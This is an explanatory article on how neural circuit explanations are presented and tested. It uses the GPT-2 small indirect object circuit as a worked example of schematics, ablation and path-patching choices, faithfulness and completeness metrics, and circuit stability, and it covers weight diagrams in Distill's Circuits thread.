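# How published neural circuit explanations are presented: schematics, interactive articles and attribution graphs

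## What a circuit explanation has to show

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers but can't tell from them alone what they do, because developers design the training process and not the method that the network learns. One common way to explain what the numbers do is to describe a circuit, which is a part of the network's computation, drawn as nodes and connections, that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.

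*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypotheses. A reader of the published result has to be able to find the parts, their proposed roles, and the experiments that support those roles. Diagrams show the parts and their roles well, but the experiments are harder to draw, and following them takes some knowledge of how the network works.

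### From tokens to a prediction

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and produce new tokens one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

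The computation begins with an embedding step, which turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Each layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), so that at every layer

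new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central to mechanistic interpretability in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers split a result into the contributions of single components.

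Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel; GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, a head adds to position i the quantity

Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ.

Here A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. The attention pattern A comes from two other matrices, which compare a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at position j. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies from there. An arrow between two tokens in a figure may show what the head copies without explaining where it attends.

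An MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. In the Dallas example, an MLP could add information about Texas at the position of "Dallas". But the prediction forms at the last position, "is", and only attention can move information there from other positions.

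After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities, and a difference of 3 makes one token about 20 times as likely as the other. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from the components, so the logits are a natural place to start searching for a circuit and work backwards.

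### Features and ablations

A feature is a unit of a network's activity that responds to a recognisable concept. It can be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes clear cases in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of neurons in an early layer responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in it responds to a different orientation.

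The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to diagram. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one line between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

The usual explanation for neurons that mix concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Olah and colleagues describe a case in InceptionV1 where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so later layers can still recover the dog signal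 as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis in large language models. They cite a 2024 result in which neurons mixed concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. Whatever the cause, many researchers now train a second network to rewrite the activations in terms of a large set of directions, with only a few active at a time, and use those directions as their features.

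A feature's label is also a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues ask for two kinds of support for it. The feature's activity should predict whether the concept is present, and changing the activity should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The simplest experiment of the second kind is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off, or replace its activity with an average, and measure the effect on the output.

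The value used to replace a component's output can affect the result. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's usual level of activity. They instead used averages over a reference set of sentences. Averaging removes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what the experiment removes. Their task depended on noticing that one of two names occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

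Ablating one component tests whether the model needs it, and ablating everything else tests whether that component is enough. Ablating a single component can give misleading results. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the task well in every case except the first layer. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task.

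### Two meanings of "circuit"

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. Each weight is a number (in an image network, a small grid of numbers) that is the same for every image, and anyone with the trained network can look it up. In a figure of such a circuit, a box stands for something the network detects, such as a curve at a certain angle, and the line to the next box shows how strongly the first feature excites or inhibits the second.

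Wang and colleagues note that they use "circuit" for something coarser. They treat the whole run of the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for picking the right name contains 26 attention heads, which they sort into 7 classes, and each box in their figure stands for one class. The label on a box names the job its heads do on this task, but the same heads may do other things elsewhere. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say in *Circuit Tracing* that they build circuits out of features because large components, such as heads and whole MLP blocks, play many unrelated roles across different texts.

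Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues developed, return to fine-grained nodes, but each graph covers only one prompt. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the nodes may be neurons or learned features. An edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them, so it is zero on any prompt where the first feature is inactive. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish research on a capability, defined by a set of example prompts, from research on a single query.

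These figures all consist of boxes joined by lines and can look much alike, but they differ in scope. One describes weights, which are the same for every input, another describes behaviour over a family of sentences, and a third describes a single prediction. If the caption doesn't state the scope, readers may assume the widest one.

### Compression and faithfulness

Every circuit figure leaves out most of the network. Compression is how much a presentation merges or omits relative to the computation it describes. Faithfulness is how closely what it shows matches what the model computes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put the two sides into one formula from information theory, where L stands for the length of a description:

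L(model's behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour, given the explanation).

The first term on the right is the complexity of the explanation. The second is how much the explanation must be corrected before it reproduces what the model does, so it grows as faithfulness falls. A one-line summary has a small first term and a large second term, and a printout of all the weights has the reverse. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting an acceptable error and then looking for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimising the total. Someone drawing a figure would therefore decide how much error readers can accept before deciding how many boxes to draw.

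In principle, an explanation can be shortened without losing anything. If two components always do the same thing, one box can stand for both, and Gauderis and colleagues show how one might restructure a model into simpler parts without changing its function. The difficulty in practice is that published diagrams are far smaller than the graphs they summarize. Ameisen and colleagues report that the attribution graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges, and often still has tens of thousands after pruning. The published diagram for the Dallas prompt has a handful of boxes, with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call such diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

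*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats faithfulness as the requirement that scientists cannot give up, but warns that a faithful circuit can still be too large to understand. Large circuits are also harder to test. As *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out, proving that no smaller circuit would do means trying every subset of the edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. A small circuit can therefore be better tested, provided that it still describes the model the researchers started with. That condition matters for the method in *Circuit Condensation*, which shrinks circuits by training the model further.

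Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. On the Dallas prompt, a model could reach "Austin" by way of Texas, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Both explanations predict the right word. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both routes side by side, which comparing outputs on that prompt could not have revealed.

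Either form holds only for the inputs the researchers tested. A circuit that accounts for average behaviour may miss a pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* considers this the more serious failure where safety is at stake. Researchers also use "faithful" for different measurements. Wang and colleagues compare the circuit's score on a task with the full model's, whereas Ameisen and colleagues check whether disturbing a feature has the effects their graph predicts. A high value on one measure does not imply a high value on the other.

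### The three formats and their readers

The interactive article is the oldest of the three formats. Its main venue was *Distill*, an online journal that published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020 as part of a thread of short articles on circuits. *Zoom In* places pictures of what features detect beside weight diagrams, which show connection strengths. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) is entirely about these diagrams.

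A schematic is a static diagram in which boxes stand for classes of components and arrows stand for information flow. The standard example is Wang and colleagues' figure of the indirect object circuit (the name-picking circuit described above), from their November 2022 preprint.

An attribution graph shows how features in a replacement model, a more interpretable stand-in for the original, contribute to one output on one prompt. Before publishing a graph, researchers usually prune it and group related features into supernodes. Attribution graphs in their present form date from 27 March 2025, when Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on its Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research.

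Researchers who want to check a result or build on it need to know exactly which components a box in a diagram contains and how the authors chose them. They also need the means to rerun the experiments. Wang and colleagues released the code for all of their experiments. Ameisen and colleagues shared the code for their graph viewer and guidance on training a replacement model.

Other readers are outsiders who want to know how the model works and will never open the full graph. For them, Lindsey and colleagues present every key result in simplified form, so that nobody has to learn the interactive viewer to follow the paper. Anthropic also published a plain-language post on the two papers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which starts from the fact that nobody programs such models directly. Outsiders are unlikely to notice what a diagram omits, so they depend on the authors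 to explain its limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples in the paper come from these successes.

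## Drawing and checking a schematic of attention heads

The indirect object circuit is a good worked example because Wang and colleagues published the experiments along with the figure, and other researchers have since retested both. The task is for GPT-2 small to predict the next word of a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name already appears twice.

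Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with common first names, places and objects. They scored each sentence by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so the model also gives substantial probability to other words. A circuit for this task doesn't have to explain that, because the score compares just the two names.

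A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that occurs more than once, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small implement this procedure, and their figure shows how.

### Reading the figure

The input sentence runs down the left side of the figure, one token per row, and each token has its own residual stream. Because heads move information between positions, the box for a class of heads usually connects two rows. The key and value arrows show which stream the heads read from, and the query and output arrows show which stream they write to. The query is grouped with the output because a head computes its query at the position where it writes.

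In the example sentence, Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads produce the same record with help from Previous Token Heads, which first copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". The Induction Heads then attend from the second "John" to "went". At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S is for subject) pick up the record from the second "John" and add it to the queries of the Name Mover Heads. The Name Mover Heads therefore attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

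The boxes for Negative Name Mover Heads and Backup Name Mover Heads don't correspond to any of the three steps. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. Backup Name Mover Heads matter mostly when the ordinary Name Mover Heads are missing.

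The table lists the heads in each class. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
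| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

That makes 26 heads. Wang and colleagues count 28 in the abstract on the ICLR conference site, and the NeurIPS listing also gives 28. They don't explain the difference. The 28 is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the preprint's appendix lists 26 heads individually.

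### Working backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by starting at the output and looking for the heads that affect it directly. To isolate direct effects, they introduced path patching, which alters what one head sends to one destination and blocks its influence through other heads. Plain ablation can't isolate them because switching off an early head also changes what later heads do.

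The method needs two versions of a sentence. In the altered version, three unrelated names replace the original ones, so no name repeats and there is no right answer. To measure the direct effect of a head h on some destination, the researchers run the model four times:

1. On the altered sentence, saving the output of every component.
2. On the original sentence, again saving everything.
3. On the original sentence with all heads fixed at their original outputs, except h, which gets its output from the altered sentence. The MLPs recompute as usual, and the researchers save what arrives at the destination.
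4. On the original sentence once more, with the saved value inserted at the destination. Everything after that point computes normally.

The effect of the path from h to the destination is the change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 with the logits as the destination lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then took the queries of the first three heads as the destination and found four more heads that mattered, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They found the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads by patching into the values of those four, and the Previous Token Heads by patching into the keys of the Induction Heads. The arrows in the figure therefore run in the opposite direction to the search.

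Path patching identifies which heads matter but not what they do. After each step, the researchers inspected where the new heads attend, guessed their function and designed an experiment to test the guess. The three Name Mover Heads, for instance, put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, applied the matrices that determine what the head writes, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

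Some other labels have weaker support. Wang and colleagues list further checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they didn't have time to run. They also point out that the Induction Heads have an unfamiliar role in this circuit. Earlier researchers gave that name to heads that continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Here the heads' output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", and they don't work out how. A reader who knows the usual meaning could easily infer too much from that label.

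### What the boxes and arrows leave out

The three-step algorithm is about crossing out a name, but what the heads mostly pass along is a location. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-Inhibition Heads with output from sentences in which the repeated name, its position, or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × P + 0.99 × T.

P is 1 when the position information is unchanged and −1 when it points to the other name. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 when the two names are swapped. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. Inverting the position alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name then had the higher logit. The arrow from the S-Inhibition box to the Name Mover box looks the same whether it carries a name or a position. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the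 Wild*, Nanda collected open questions from the paper's authors, including how the heads encode position.

The figure also omits the MLPs, although they affect almost everything in it. Path patching lets the MLPs between a head and its destination recompute, so a single arrow can include the effects of several MLPs on the signal. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP running when they tested the circuit, so its scores include the MLPs' help. That help is substantial, since knocking out all the MLPs after the first brings the logit difference down to −1.1. In other models, a diagram of attention heads might miss most of the mechanism. In the list that Nanda published, Arthur Conmy, one of the authors, suggests that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task by combining MLPs. The figure also leaves out the normalisation steps, whose effect Wang and colleagues say they don't understand.

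An arrow doesn't show how many connections it merges or how strong they are. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) counts 110 edges in this circuit, far more than the number of arrows in the figure.

Heads in the same box can also differ considerably. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-Inhibition Heads from the circuit, its logit difference fell to 0.24. Restoring 7.3 alone raised it to 0.43, and restoring 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. Of the four Induction Heads, 5.5 and 6.9 passed the standard tests for induction. The other two have less clear attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy". The Backup Name Mover box is the most mixed. Four of its eight heads closely resemble Name Mover Heads, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. The researchers chose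 these eight with a cutoff on effect size that they call arbitrary, but they say the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

### Testing the circuit against the model

To test whether the heads in the figure can do the task alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over the altered sentences. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Their measure, which they call faithfulness, compares only these two average scores, so a circuit can score well while using a different method from the model's, or just one of several methods the model uses.

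The backup heads show that, in practice, a small drop after an ablation doesn't mean the missing component was unimportant. Wang and colleagues had noticed that each class contains several similar heads, so they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Later heads that had contributed little before the knockout now copied the name to the output, and the Negative Name Mover Heads became less negative. They guess that dropout is the cause, because this training technique switches off random parts of the network and so favors models that can work without them.

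They therefore added a stricter test, knockout completeness. Suppose a model contains two separate pathways and either is enough to give the right answer. A figure with only one of them would recover all of the performance. The omission shows up when researchers remove that pathway from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then fails while the model carries on. In general, if F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

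|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

and a complete circuit keeps it small for every K.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues removed random sets, then whole classes, and the circuit and the model stayed close in both cases. They then used a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the head that most worsens the match between the two. This found sets with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference being explained. One of these sets contains heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three different boxes. Because the worst sets mix heads from different classes, they don't show what the figure is missing.

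The last criterion is minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. A head passes if removing some set of other heads makes its contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, but the weakest backup heads contributed only 0.04, about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit made up of the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Previous Token Heads plus two heads each from the Induction and Duplicate Token classes. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and leaves out the negative and backup heads altogether. Its score was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by recovered performance alone, the smaller circuit is the better explanation. But removing random sets or whole classes was enough to show that it is incomplete, since the model kept working after knockouts that disabled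 the naive circuit. (Under the greedy search, both did about equally badly.)

The naive circuit probably scores well because its errors cancel. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backup heads lowers it, so the total can land near 3.56 even when both groups are missing. A simpler diagram can therefore score better than a fuller one while explaining less. Anyone choosing between two versions of a schematic needs a test such as knockout completeness as well as the headline percentage.

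Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria of this kind into formal statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Circuits written into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

### Changing the details of the test

The 87% figure depends on how the researchers switched off, or ablated, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such an experiment, including what value replaces an activation and whether the ablation applies to whole components or to single connections. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

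Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit with different settings. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so a head in the circuit could still influence parts of the model that the figure doesn't connect it to. When Miller and colleagues cut those extra connections, the circuit's score rose to a median well above 100%. A score above 100% is a mismatch, because it means that the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the model does. They call this result concerning because cutting every connection outside the circuit is the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues claim. The score fell when the replacement values came from single altered sentences instead of an average, and also when the ablation ignored token positions.

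The percentage also depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages when they computed a ratio for each sentence and averaged those. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%, because the second sentence counts as 1,000%. In the real data, some sentences had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual sentences.

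Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit performs. Outputs averaged over sentences with three different names still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Replacing the outputs with zeros would destroy that information, so a circuit that passed would also need the parts that work out that a name is due. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a caption that describes the figure as how GPT-2 small completes the sentence covers both, while the figure shows only the choice between names.

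Testing single connections has different effects in different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of open research models. Testing whole components, with all their outgoing connections kept, inflated the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In the indirect object circuit, testing whole components hid the fact that the drawn connections overshoot. Because the error can go in either direction, authors can't correct for it afterwards, so they should test the individual connections if their figure shows them.

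An average can also hide kinds of sentence on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired 1,000 task sentences with 1,000 altered ones and looked for the pairs on which circuit and model differed most. It compared their full probability distributions over the next token using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the indirect object circuit, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This test was harsher than the original one because the altered sentence could have a different object and place as well as different names, and because it penalised differences on every token, not just the two names. Still, these were ordinary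 sentences from the task, and nothing in the figure indicates that the circuit does worse on sentences with romantic objects.

### Sentences that break the algorithm

If GPT-2 small works by ruling out repeated names, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary something. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. The added length doesn't explain the errors, because the rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's.

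This is a success for the figure, because it led the authors to a weakness that they then confirmed. They caution that the examples are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit. They also don't fully understand how the model handles these sentences. The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never came up in the original data. The three-step algorithm also predicts a larger drop in accuracy than they found. It would cross out both names and leave no answer, yet the model was still right about three times out of four.

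Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind, repeating the indirect object once in some and twice in others.

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Indirect object occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Indirect object occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

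The model performs worse as the indirect object's name repeats, but the circuit's performance barely drops. On the sentences where the algorithm should have failed most badly, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences, only the second "John" sends useful information to the duplicate-detecting heads, so the circuit includes a path to them from that position only. The test replaces the input from all other positions with averages. When "Mary" also occurs twice, the full model detects both repetitions and has to choose between them, but the circuit can detect only the repetition of "John", so the ablation in effect removes the need to choose. One S-Inhibition Head, 8.6, divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model but strongly favours "John"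 in the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

They then repeated the path patching on the new sentences to find out how the model handles them. This identified the same 26 heads and no new ones. The circuit lacked 10 connections from the second "Mary", and another 10 when the name occurred a third time. Adding these brought recovered performance to 77% and 78%, which is lower than the original 87%, but the circuit now gets worse on the same sentences as the model does.

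The boxes in the figure are correct for a wider range of sentences than the arrows are. The same heads do similar jobs when both names repeat, but an arrow that starts only at the second "John" is correct only for sentences in which no other name repeats. Neither the figure nor the written algorithm shows this difference. Nainani and colleagues partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Previous Token Head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the indirect object.

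### Whether another search would find the same circuit

In the original sentences, the indirect object comes first in half of the possible arrangements ("Mary and John … John") and the subject comes first in the other half ("John and Mary … John"). Wang and colleagues drew one figure for both, but Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers more of the model's performance when the subject comes first.

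Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each sentence by finding which earlier components wrote the information that made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups by name order. Name Mover Head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. When the subject comes first, the right name is the second of the pair, and four heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". That mark would pick out the wrong name in the other order, where 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their test for having a meaningful label. The grouping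 has some independent support, because when *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clustered GPT-2's prompts, those with the same name order also mostly ended up together.

A figure of attention heads can accurately merge the two orders because they share many heads. But the merged figure hides that the head in a single box can perform the same function with different inputs. To show this, authors could add a small second panel, or at least a caption that gives both orders and notes where they differ.

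A search may also give a different result on a fresh sample of sentences. Most researchers now find circuits with automatic methods, which estimate the importance of every connection and keep those with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran one such method on 100 random resamples of each dataset, for three tasks (including this one) and three models. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have that index if they shared about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average is above 0.8.

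Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact importance of connections in GPT-2 small, the values still varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The usual approximations increased the variation. Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. In one Llama model, one version of the method produced an indirect object circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.071. That comparison deserves less weight than the others because its circuits weren't good explanations of the model. They had at most 12 edges and made a different prediction from the model on more than two thirds of the inputs.

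*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose circuits vary less between samples and are about as faithful. It also treats each sentence template separately, because different templates activate distinct circuits. Some of the instability in earlier work may therefore come from averaging several circuits together.

However, two different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable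 sets of connections, and they recommend testing each circuit on the other's inputs before claiming that the model does two different things. Franco and colleagues' case for two mechanisms rests mainly on what the signals contain, so this test would strengthen it.

Anyone drawing a schematic has to decide which connections to include. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search on 1,000 random subsets of the example sentences and keeps only the connections selected consistently. It proves that, with 99.9% confidence, these connections would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or swapped a limited number of examples. On the indirect object task, this left 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary search, and both circuits gave the right name every time. Even 12.9% is well over a thousand connections in GPT-2 small, so an author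 would still have to group most of them into boxes.

*CIRCUS* (2026) applies a similar idea to the researcher's own settings. It counts how often each connection appears across many reasonable configurations and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. An author could draw core connections as solid lines and contingent ones as dashed lines, a distinction the original figure lacks. The experiments so far cover models of one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts. Neither approach can detect a component that every search leaves out. If researchers only look at attention heads, the MLPs will be missing from the figure however stable it is.

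## Building an interactive article around the weights

The articles in *Distill*'s Circuits thread, unlike the indirect object figure, explain a network's weights. They appeared from March 2020 into 2021 and mainly cover InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. *Distill*'s editors judged that a group could work through that many one by one.

The thread's editors thought such work suited short papers, each on a single circuit or a small family of features, a much narrower topic than machine learning papers usually have. The thread therefore links nine short articles, and the editors invited experts in neighbouring fields to publish critical comments beside them. Anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel. The editors described the contents as early-stage exploratory research and warned that the format might be terrible.

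Because the articles are web pages, one figure can hold more views than would fit on a printed page. The thread's overview of the first five layers shows a picture for each neuron. Clicking on a picture opens that neuron's connections to the 50 neurons it is most strongly tied to in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. In *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), clicking on a grid of photographs replaces them with drawings of what made the neuron respond to each one.

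### Turning a table of weights into a diagram

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. The weights between two layers form an array with four dimensions:

W[horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron, output neuron].

The weights from one input neuron to one output neuron form a small grid, such as 5 × 5, with one weight for each offset. A positive weight means that the input neuron excites the output neuron when it fires at that offset, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the output neuron.

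The grid alone explains very little because it connects two numbered neurons without showing what either detects. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues compare weights to the instructions in a compiled program, which are hard to follow until someone works out what each stored value stands for. The first layer is an exception because its inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so anyone can view its weights as tiny colour images. Researchers often publish these images, but they rarely publish the weights between deeper layers.

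The thread's solution is to label each neuron with a picture. The pictures come from feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result shows what the neuron detects. Voss and colleagues use these pictures the way programmers use variable names. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, gives the example of a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs. From the photographs alone, it could be detecting snouts or a kind of fur, but its picture combines snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head.

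With these labels, an author can build a weight diagram in four steps:

1. Choose the later neuron to explain.
2. Rank the earlier neurons by the size of their weights to it and keep the top few.
3. Draw the grid of weights for each one, marking which are positive and which are negative.
4. Put the feature picture of each earlier neuron beside its grid, along with the picture of the later neuron.

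If two families of neurons interact, the author can arrange the grids in a table, with one family down the side and the other along the top.

Most of the loss happens in the second step. There are many small weights besides the few large ones, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the computation the small weights contain. They suspect it could be important, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

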